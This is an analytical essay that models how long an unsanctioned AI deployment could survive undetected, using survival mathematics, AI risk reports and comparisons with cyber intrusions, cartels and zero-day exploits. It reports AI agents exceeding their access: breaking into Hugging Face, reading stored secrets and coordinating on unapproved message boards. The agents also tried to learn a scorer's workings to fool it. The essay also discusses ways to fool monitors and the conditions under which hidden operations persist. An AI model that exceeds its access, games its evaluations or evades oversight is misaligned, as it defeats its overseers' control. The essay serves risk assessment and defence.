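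The early evidence on replication was mixed. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, covered many of the separate skills needed for replication, and its results suggested that models of the time fell short. Pan and colleagues tried fewer but more complete scenarios that year and reported successful replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews both and treats each as weak evidence. Neither study showed an AI replicating repeatedly without human help despite realistic obstacles.

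*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which models' measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate, so these scores measure what models can do when asked.

A birth–death model needs a rate per day, which these scores don't provide. If 60% were the chance that a complete attempt succeeds, one attempt every ten days would give a replacement rate of 0.06 a day, just above the failure rate of 0.05 in the earlier example. At a 5% chance of success, the rate would be 0.005, and the deployment would certainly die out. But if replication takes five separate steps and each succeeds 60% of the time, only 8% of attempts succeed. The deployment would then need an attempt about every day and a half to match the failure rate, and each attempt would give staff another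 chance to notice it.

Tests would be more useful if they measured losses and replacements together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a step toward this, a scenario in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services that an agent has to keep available. A test like that could estimate both λ and μ if it ran for long enough, but only for an environment where nobody is looking for the copies.

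## What would months or years of undetected operation require?

Solving the survival formula for the hazard shows how low the risk would have to be for a deployment to reach a given age. For a deployment to have a chance p of lasting t days, its average hazard over those days can't exceed

h = −ln(p)/t.

The largest total hazard per day, from all causes together, is then:

| Time to survive | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
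|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 7.7% | 2.3% | 0.35% |
| 90 days | 2.6% | 0.77% | 0.12% |
| 1 year | 0.63% | 0.19% | 0.029% |
| 3 years | 0.21% | 0.063% | 0.0096% |

Raising the chance of survival from 50% to 90% requires a hazard 6.6 times lower, whatever the period. A 90% chance of surviving a year requires a constant hazard of 0.029% a day, which implies a mean lifetime of nine and a half years.

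The same limits apply when the risk comes from separate events. If all the risk came from one hurdle a month, such as an audit or a large bill, the deployment would need a 94% chance of clearing each one to have a 50% chance of lasting a year, and a 99.1% chance of clearing each one to have a 90% chance. If the risk came from ten actions a day, no more than one action in about 5,300 could end the deployment for it to have a 50% chance of lasting a year, or one in about 35,000 for a 90% chance.

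If the hazard changes over time, its average must still meet the same limits, so a dangerous start is hard to make up for. Ten days at 5% a day add 0.5 to the cumulative hazard, which can total only 0.693 over a year if the deployment is to have even odds of surviving undetected. The hazard could then average no more than 0.054% a day for the other 355 days. For 90% odds, the total can be only 0.105, which this deployment would pass on its third day.

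### Error, repair and detection together

With repair, the total hazard is d + φ(1 − c), where d is the detection hazard and φ(1 − c) is the hazard from unrepaired faults. The figures below are based on one fault every ten days, with the permitted hazard split equally between detection and unrepaired faults. The last column is the average time staff would take to find and stop the deployment if nothing else ended it.

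| Target | Share of faults repaired | Average time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 30 days | 88% | 87 days |
| 90% odds of 30 days | 98.2% | 1.6 years |
| Even odds of a year | 99.1% | 2.9 years |
| 90% odds of a year | 99.86% | 19 years |

On a generous reading of the tests by Cao and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex would repair about 85% of its faults. The unrepaired faults would leave a fatal hazard of 1.5% a day, so a 50% chance of surviving 30 days would require a detection hazard below 0.8% a day. The other three targets would be out of reach even with no risk of detection.

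Time horizons imply similarly strict limits. An agent with a 40-hour horizon that each day does work that would take a human 24 hours fails about 0.42 times a day. If half of the permitted hazard is set aside for detection, at most about one failure in 440 could be fatal for the agent to have an even chance of surviving a year, and about one in 2,900 for a 90% chance.

The chance of surviving all the risks can't exceed the chance of surviving the largest one, so a very low hazard from one risk can't make up for a high hazard from another. A hazard of 0.5% a day from either faults or detection would by itself cut the chance of lasting a year to 16%. If the two risks are equal, a 90% chance of surviving both requires about a 95% chance of surviving each. If running out of money, an expired budget and a voluntary stop are added as equal risks, the same 90% overall requires about a 98% chance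 of surviving each of the five.

Splitting the hazard unequally between detection and unrepaired faults helps little. If detection made up nine-tenths of the total hazard, a deployment could have even odds of lasting a year with an average time to detection of 1.6 years instead of 2.9, but the agents would have to repair 99.8% of their faults.

Backup copies lower the error hazard but raise the detection hazard. Growth raises the detection hazard much further, since ten copies that doubled every 14 days would number about 700 million after a year. A deployment that stayed undetected for a year would almost certainly have stopped growing early or grown very slowly, which would also limit the harm it could do.

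### One attempt or a thousand

All these limits apply to a single deployment chosen in advance. The chance that at least one deployment lasts a year could be much higher, because it rises with the number that start.

Under a 10% daily hazard, the average life is 10 days. If 1,000 independent deployments are running, their combined hazard is 1,000 times as high, so the first ending comes after an average of 10/1,000 days. The other 999 are then as good as new, because a constant hazard has no memory, and the next ending takes another 10/999 days on average. Adding up all the waits gives the average life of the longest-lived deployment:

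10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 75 days.

For a large number of attempts N, the sum in brackets is close to ln(N) + 0.58, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 23 days.

| Attempts | Average life of the longest | Chance that one lasts 30 days | Chance that one lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 29 days | 40% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 52 days | 99% | 1.2% |
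| 1,000 | 75 days | almost 100% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 98 days | almost 100% | 71% |

Even when most deployments end within days, many attempts can therefore produce one that lasts a month or two. Reaching a year would take far too many attempts, since at a hazard of 10% a day it would take about five quadrillion to get even odds that one lasted that long.

The chance that at least one deployment lasts a year depends heavily on the number of attempts. At a hazard of 2% a day, only about one deployment in 1,500 would last that long, but with 1,000 attempts the chance that at least one would is 49%. A single deployment would need a hazard about a tenth as high, 0.19% a day, for the same odds. Raising the odds from even to 90% is also much easier with 1,000 attempts than with one, since the hazard has to fall only from 2.0% to 1.7% a day.

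Differences between deployments matter even more. If one attempt in 100 faced a hazard of 0.19% a day and the rest faced 10%, the average hazard would still be 9.9%. But out of 1,000 attempts, about ten would face the lower hazard, and each of those would have a 50% chance of lasting a year. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 lasted a year would therefore be 99%.

These results assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model at one company would not be. If the 1,000 attempts were really ten groups of 100, and all the attempts in a group ended together, the longest would last 29 days on average instead of 75. A common-cause failure would also shorten the longest survival time. If all 1,000 deployments started together and, in addition to the 10% daily hazard each one faces, searches that end every running deployment occurred at a rate of 1% a day, the longest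 would last 52 days on average.

Defenders would also learn from the attempts they caught. If staff found half of 1,000 deployments, monitoring would be very unlikely to stay the same through all 500 discoveries. If the first discovery doubled the hazard for every later attempt, the longest of them would last about 37 days. Attempts spread across several companies, with different models and monitoring, would be closer to independent, at least until the companies shared what they had found.

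### How current agents compare

The most direct assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded from this that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it highly robust.

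The companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of their information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to veto the report.

METR reports that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. METR also knows of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, took egregious steps to gain long-term power, so the motive is less certain than the ability.

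A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's defences by playing the part of a misbehaving AI inside the company, and disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they do their difficult thinking in readable text.

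METR did not estimate how often investigations start, which may matter more for a small deployment than what happens once one begins. If every investigation ended the deployment and nothing else could, a deployment would need an average of at least 527 days between investigations to have a 50% chance of lasting a year. If only half of investigations ended it, an average of 263 days would be enough.

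METR's assessment covers February and March, and agents have improved since. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months, they are now about five times as long. Suppose that in March errors and detection each carried a 1% daily risk of ending a deployment, and that the risk from errors has since fallen to 0.2% while the risk from detection hasn't changed. The median lifetime would have risen from 35 days to 58, but the chance of lasting a year would still be only 1.3%. Sustained survival therefore depends on whether agents' ability to avoid detection has improved as fast as their other abilities.

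*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, suggests that models' ability to evade detection hasn't improved as fast as their ability to hack. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one set, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top tier. On evasion, the two models scored almost the same, 52% and 51%. If this pattern holds more widely, detection will increasingly be what limits how long an unsanctioned deployment survives.

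The UK government's latest tests also measured models' ability to attack much better than their ability to stay hidden. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the designers had planted no way to break in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

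The models were tested with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute has said that its test networks carry no penalty for setting off alerts, so a model that set off hundreds could score as well as one that set off none. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the detection hazard from the results.

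A high daily hazard offers less protection against harm that needs little time. At a 10% daily hazard, a deployment would have a 94% chance of surviving 15.4 hours. At a 50% daily hazard, it would still have a 73% chance. A company could therefore make month-long survival almost impossible and still be exposed to an attack that finishes by the next morning.

Anthropic's own case for low risk also relies on what its models can't do. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations the report lists are that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and might change suddenly with scale.

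Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

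Any forecast depends on why the risk is low. If a rogue deployment would fail soon because agents are clumsy, its expected lifetime will grow as models improve, but if it would fail because monitoring is good, its lifetime will grow only if agents improve faster than the monitors.

In October, *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) still judged AIs relatively bad at hiding what they had done from human reviewers. Two months later, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Both could easily be true, in which case the detection hazard is still fairly high but has started to fall.

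### Could people shut down an AI that had spread?

METR's finding that no rogue deployment could withstand a high-priority shutdown effort applies to agents inside an AI company, which controls the machines they run on. No single organisation controls all the machines an AI could run on outside the company. AI safety researchers have debated since at least 2024 whether the world could shut down a roughly human-level AI running copies of itself in many places.

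Those who expect the copies to be difficult to shut down point out that many suitable chips are spread around the world, that governments track few of them, and that insurgent groups and criminal hacking networks have been hard to eliminate completely. If the copies ran as many separate groups, no single raid would shut them all down, which in a survival model means a low rate of common-cause failure.

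The other side replies that the more work such agents do, the easier they are to find, and that governments could make computing power hard for them to buy. The agents would also have far fewer chips than the leading companies, so they would fall behind unless the companies slowed down. And if governments could agree on a slowdown, they could probably agree to cut off rogue agents too. This last reply may be weak because a legitimate AI project needs human employees, whom governments can find and regulate, and a rogue project might not need any.

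The two sides disagree less than they seem to. People who doubt that every copy could be found mostly accept that governments could keep the agents' share of the world's computing power small, and that conditions would get worse for the agents over time. People who expect a successful response mostly mean one that limits the agents' scale and influence, which doesn't require finding every copy.

A birth–death model shows how both could be right. Suppose 1,000 copies each start another at a rate of 0.06 a day and fail at 0.05 a day, and a worldwide campaign removes each copy at a further 0.05 a day. The average number of copies halves in 17 days and falls by 90% in 58, but the median time until the last copy stops is 159 days. If the campaign removes only 0.005 a day, the copies still multiply faster than they disappear and will almost certainly never die out. A fairly small difference in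 how quickly people find copies could therefore decide whether a campaign succeeds.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times. Participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so identifying the attacker could delay the response. However, the scenario assumed the wide spread from the start, so the exercise is no evidence that an AI could achieve it.

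Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found that none of them was reliable and that each risked catastrophic side effects.

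That is a strong reason not to count on stopping a distributed AI with a single action, but a much weaker reason to expect one to last for years. Vermeer chose options that one government could in principle carry out quickly and alone against an imminent catastrophe. Ordinary measures, such as seizing machines and blocking payments, might not end a deployment within a week but could still create a hazard high enough to end it within a year.

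Some recent developments make survival easier, and others make it harder. One argument in 2024 was that keeping a few copies running takes only ordinary skills, while the more dangerous scenarios require expert hacking, which was still a long way off. The Zero Energy results show that AI systems have since largely closed that gap, at least against a network with no defenders. Meanwhile, companies have begun to build tools that cut off the credentials and computing power agents need, Axios reports. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would go further by using chips that stop working without a valid licence. This would require the cooperation of every country that has such chips, and the current technology would first have to become much harder to tamper with.

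Starting the response early may matter more than the choice of tools. If the stronger campaign in the birth–death example started when there were ten copies instead of 1,000, the median time to remove the last copy would fall from 159 days to 47. The average total running time left to the agents would fall much further, from 25,000 copy-days to 250.

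## How long have real unsanctioned AI operations lasted?

The closest recorded case to a rogue deployment is probably the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had started the agents for training and testing, so they were not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But nobody had approved the message boards the agents used to share discoveries and divide up work. The first board lasted 54 days and the second lasted 11.

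Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, which gives the times of many events to the minute. Its times are in UTC, as are those here. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning between June 26 and July 13. They work at METR and Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI, though the company could remove confidential details from what they published.

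### The first message board

On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service asking other agents for a file it needed. By the next day, other agents had found notes like this and begun to add their own. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The June 27 alert also led staff to the board, but they let the run continue. Late on July 4, the agents' activity brought the service down, and the next day staff found that agents had taken control of it and switched it off.

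Someone at OpenAI had therefore noticed the board after about 14 days, but it lasted another 40. Stopping the run at the June 27 alert, when the board was already 46 days old, would have shortened the board's life by only eight days. A prompt response to the late-May sighting would have shortened it by nearly 40.

The staged model of detection assumes that staff understand a deployment before they remove it. Here they removed the board first, which OpenAI says was a side effect of rebuilding the service. The ending still counts as detection, because the outage alerted staff to what the agents were doing. But a deployment can evidently also end because staff have another reason to repair something it relies on.

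The board may not have been in use for the whole 54 days. In Willison's timeline, one model's training run started on May 7 and another's on June 11, and by June 17 agents were exchanging messages on a second copy of the service. The later model could read what earlier agents had left, so messages may have sat unread between runs until different agents found them. That would be one long operation if we measure how long the shared record lasted, but several shorter ones if we measure how long agents were running.

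The start date also depends partly on definition. Counting from April 20, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the service, would give 76 days. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI researchers, seems to place the first note within a day or so of May 7. May 12 is the better date, because the later technical report distinguishes the first message, written that day, from a file written by accident on May 8.

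### The second board and the attack

OpenAI went three days without a board after the first one was removed. The rebuilt service was running early on July 6, tests resumed on July 7, and agents began creating a new board at 16:01 on July 8. Wijk and colleagues date its first real message to about 23:00. Both times could be right, since they also report that the board's founder asked other agents for help seven hours after its first test entries.

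The clean-up had removed the first board without fixing what led agents to create it. Many agents still had impossible tasks, and while the first board existed, OpenAI had trained the agents that later set up the new one. If we treat the two boards as one operation with a short break, it lasted 68 days.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the new board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack took part.

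Agents first got data out of Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday, July 11. They were still copying data at 00:54 on July 13, and Hugging Face shut them out later that day, so their access lasted between 44 and 67 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses AI to separate real threats from routine security signals. The company announced the break-in on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

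OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on July 19, nearly 11 days after the second board began. Staff started stopping the runs at 17:37, removed the board in the first hours of July 20, and found the link to Hugging Face later that day. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

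The first sighting of the first board came with 74% of its life remaining, so a faster response would have shortened its life a great deal. About 98% of the second board's life had passed before the alert, so responding faster would have ended it a few hours sooner at most.

Those few hours still affected how much damage was done. Axios reports that agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. According to the technical report, this happened at 14:43 on July 19, more than two and a half hours after the alert. A quicker response would hardly have changed how long the second board lasted, but it might have stopped the agents from reading the secrets.

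OpenAI took longer to account for every copy of the models involved. The company reported that it had shut down all work with that family of internal models by July 23, then found another little-used version and shut it down on July 29. Running that version was not itself a rogue deployment, but staff needed nine days after containment to find it on the company's own computers, even with the whole company responding.

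### Many runs ended without detection

Agent activity fell sharply a week before OpenAI noticed anything. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily number of agent actions that Hugging Face reconstructed: 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. From these numbers alone, a reader might conclude that discovery began driving the agents out on July 12.

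Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, but much of the activity had already ended around 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time. All 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that helped with their tasks.

Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended together. The agents came from two batches with different start times and had not discussed running out of budget at that point, so an outside process probably killed them.

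In an estimate of how long OpenAI took to detect its agents, these runs are censored on July 12, because they had gone undetected until then and nobody knows how much longer that would have lasted. Counting them as detections would make OpenAI's monitoring look much better than it was.

Treating these operations as censored is reasonable if a computer fault or routine restart ended them, but not if an automatic limit stopped the most active agents, because those agents were probably also the easiest to notice.

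The board survived the loss of its leading agents. Others could still read what those agents had left, and messages continued until July 19. Some handovers were deliberate. For example, about ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. In this case, spare agents protected the operation against the loss of any one of them, as the models of replacement predict, but not against the loss of the service they all used, which is how the first board ended.

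### Other cases with dates

OpenAI's later reviews found more cases, though few have full dates. OpenAI (2026) reported on July 28 that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. The technical report adds that on May 26, agents in unrelated research used other people's credentials to create a project on Hugging Face. The public learned of this three months later. OpenAI took 54 days to detect what its agent had done in the Australian statistics portal case.

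Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that they involved six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, and that four of those six reached the same organisation. That rate, about one run in 23,500, is a minimum because Anthropic's wider search later found another case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models got onto the internet because another company's test environment was set up wrongly.

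| Case | Start | First noticed | Understood | Stopped | How it ended | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first board | May 12 | About May 26 | After it had ended | July 5 | Staff switched off the service | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, second board | July 8 | July 19 | July 20 | July 19–20 | Staff stopped the runs and removed the board | OpenAI |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | July 20 | July 13 | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Hugging Face |
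| OpenAI, Australian portal | June 18 | August 11 | By September 24 | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, earliest case in the July disclosure | April | July | By July 30 | Before the review | Run had finished | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, case found later | January | August | August or later | Before the review | Run had finished | Anthropic |

The dates in the table show how long unsanctioned activity continued in the first three cases, but for Anthropic's cases they show only how long the company took to discover activity that had already ended. That delay was between 82 and 120 days for the April case and six to eight months for the January one, though the runs themselves may have lasted only hours. Using these delays as lifetimes would greatly exaggerate how long such activity can survive.

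The delays also depended mostly on when someone decided to look. The State of AI reports that Anthropic's review came only after OpenAI's disclosure of July 21. The review took nine days at most. The hazard of discovery was probably close to zero for months, then jumped for every old case at once. A model in which the hazard jumps when another company discloses a case therefore fits better than one in which it rises steadily as traces accumulate.

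Outsiders detected intrusions inconsistently. Hugging Face ended the break-in about six days before OpenAI's own alert, while two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. When a deployment spreads to other people's systems, more people have a chance to find it, but how much this raises the hazard of detection depends on whose systems they are.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it didn't have to escape. We can't infer from the report's date how long the actions continued, so we left the case out of the table.

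### What the agents were trying to do

The OpenAI agents were trying to pass their tests, and staying in operation was at most a means to that. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but thought the scorer might check how they got them, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

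An operation like this could easily end sooner than one that was trying to last. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, and agents that cared about avoiding staff might not have caused an outage. Some agents also took risks that a deployment built to survive would avoid, running experiments that might ruin their own runs so that the group could learn more. A number of them crashed or ended their runs as a result. None of these losses ended the board, but they show that agents don't always put their own survival first.

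In another respect, the agents' situation was easier than a rogue deployment's would be. OpenAI expected them to be running and supplied their computing power, so they had no bills to pay. The 54 days are therefore very weak evidence about the risk of running out of money, or about the mistakes agents would make if they had to maintain their own machines. The 54 days mostly measure how long staff took to notice and stop misconduct by agents that were authorized to run.

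### How much two endings can tell us

The two boards ran for about 65 days combined before they ended. If both faced the same constant hazard, the best estimate is two endings in 65 days, or 3.1% a day, which implies a median lifetime of 23 days. But with only two endings, the 95% interval runs from 0.37% to 8.5% a day. The median could be anywhere from eight to 187 days, and the chance of lasting a year could be anywhere from practically zero to 26%.

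Even that interval is too narrow. It doesn't account for the possibility that the first board's run was interrupted, and it depends on the boards being independent, although they shared some staff and systems. It also covers only boards that somebody found. Other recorded incidents don't help much, since even Bouke's audit contains only 22 and most lack complete dates.

The records may be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13, but they saw only one transcript from before the first board was wiped. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and those agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. They also had to reconstruct when most individual actions happened. An error of an hour or so would hardly affect a lifetime of 11 days, though it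 could change the order of events within a day.

The two reports differ on whether agents managed to falsify any records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer. The researchers can't rule out having missed subtler changes, but the main dates are unlikely to be badly wrong because they are also supported by server logs, alerts and Hugging Face's separate investigation.

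### Monitoring since July

OpenAI already had monitors that checked the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misconduct. The monitors did not cover the tests in which the incident took place, so even a perfect monitor would have missed these agents. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

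The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That would put the alert no later than 04:38 on July 10, less than 37 hours after the second board began. If staff then took the full 30 minutes they are allowed before pausing a run, the board would have lasted about 37 hours, roughly a seventh of the 11 days it actually lasted.

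Other changes address the slow response to the first board. OpenAI is writing rules on which warning signs staff must pass on and who can stop a run. It is also building tools to halt every test of a given type at once and end a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer. Hugging Face says a serious signal now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have slowed its response in July.

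Researchers therefore shouldn't pool these lifetimes with those of later incidents as if the hazard had stayed the same. A similar board at OpenAI would probably end much sooner today. But 37 hours is close to a best case, because OpenAI improved its monitor with the July behaviour in mind, then tested it on that same behaviour. That figure also depends on agents writing out their plans as openly as these did.

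## What do the lifetimes of other hidden operations suggest?

Two endings at one company are too few to give a useful rate, but researchers have measured how long some kinds of hidden human operations last. Four worth comparing are break-ins to computer networks, price-fixing cartels, software flaws that their finders keep secret, and conspiracies inside large institutions.

### Intruders in computer networks

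Security companies measure dwell time, the time between the start of a hidden operation and its discovery. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the median dwell time was 14 days for the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. According to Fixed Intel, the median was 146 days in 2015 and 10 in 2023.

Under a constant hazard, a median of 14 days means a 5.0% chance of discovery each day, about ten times the rate in 2015. Some of that increase may come from ransomware, because attackers who want a ransom have to announce themselves. In 2025 the attackers informed the victim in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases. If being informed by the attacker doesn't count as detection, the detection hazard is about 4.3% a day.

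A constant hazard fits these intrusions badly. The median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. At a constant hazard of 5.0% a day, only 0.24% of intrusions would last 122 days. If espionage and IT workers made up a tenth of Mandiant's cases, at least 5% of all cases would have lasted that long, about 20 times as many. The hazard for the whole group must therefore fall with time, though this could easily be frailty, with the intruders who are easiest to detect being caught first.

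The mix of cases also affects the trend. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and North Korean workers, so defenders didn't necessarily get slower at finding any one kind of intruder.

Victims found 52% of the intrusions themselves and heard about another 34% from outsiders. ZeroHunt gives median dwell times of about nine days for the first group and 25 for the second. The second group's median was 11 days in 2024. If the daily chance of discovery by the victim and the daily chance of discovery by an outsider were each constant and the same for every intrusion, the two medians would be equal. The gap suggests that outsiders mostly report intrusions that the victim's own monitoring was unlikely to catch.

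Dwell time ends at discovery, so it excludes the time needed to remove the intruder. It also covers only intrusions that somebody discovered and hired Mandiant to investigate.

### Price-fixing cartels

Secret price-fixing agreements between companies can last for years. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, estimated that US federal authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of indicting a given conspiracy in any one year. They fitted a birth–death model, in which new conspiracies form and existing ones end at steady rates, to the durations of conspiracies in a large sample of Justice Department cases.

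Those probabilities correspond to a hazard of 0.038% to 0.051% a day and a median lifetime of 3.7 to 5.0 years. The model assumes a constant hazard, so the estimate does little to show whether a cartel becomes safer or more exposed with age.

The American figure is an upper limit because cartels that are never caught don't enter the data, and including them would lower the rate. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008), which applied the same method to Europe, describes the figure as conditional on detection.

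*Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities* (Merino Troncoso, 2021) reports an annual detection probability of about 15% for cartels discovered between 2011 and 2016. This agrees with the earlier estimate, which is some evidence that the arithmetic is right, but both estimates use the same method and could share its faults.

### Secretly held software flaws

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw with no publicly available fix. Governments and criminals keep some of these flaws secret so they can use them to break into computers. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) from a private research group they called BUSBY. The records ran from 2002 to 2016.

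Ablon and Bogart followed 127 of the exploits from the day BUSBY found the flaw until somebody else made it public. About half were still secret when the study ended, and they treated those as censored. The data are unusually good for a survival model because BUSBY knew about the flaws that were still secret as well as the ones that had become public.

The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8, and the median was 5.1 years. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Lifetimes showed no statistically significant difference by type of flaw, platform or whether the source code was open, though the sample was too small to rule out real differences.

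Ablon and Bogart judged the hazard to be roughly constant at 14.5% a year, or 0.040% a day, but it may have fallen after the first year. In their life table, 26 of the 127 flaws became public in the first year, a hazard of about 23% a year after allowing for censored cases. Over the next five years the hazard averaged 11% a year. Frailty could again explain the drop, if some flaws were easier to find than others.

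The estimated rate also depends on which flaws are counted. Ablon and Bogart left out 13 "immortal" flaws in software that nobody maintains any more, and 21 that disappeared when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons. Leaving them out removes years in which these flaws went undiscovered, so it probably raises the estimated hazard. With the whole collection included, only 5.8% of the stockpile became public in a typical year, or about 0.016% a day.

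Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may be unusual, and that the study measures how often flaws become public, whereas critics of secrecy mostly worry that another government will find the same flaw and keep quiet. The date a flaw becomes public is still useful for a survival model, though somebody may have known about the flaw earlier.

### Conspiracies

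Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, modelled how long a secret survives when many people share it. Each person has a small chance p of leaking it in a year, and one leak is enough to expose everyone. With N people, the yearly hazard is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

and the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−φt). For small groups φ is very nearly pN, so twice as many people means twice the hazard.

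Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Faulty forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

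Grimes used the lowest rate, to be generous to the conspirators. At that rate, a group could have up to 1,257 members and still keep the risk of exposure over ten years below 5%. At the FBI rate, the limit would be 21.

The critics found several problems. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of the curves for the chance of exposure by a given date went down over time, which is impossible. Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into a formula that requires a constant one. In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that uses the hazard added up over time, H(t) in survival analysis. The results for a constant number of people didn't change.

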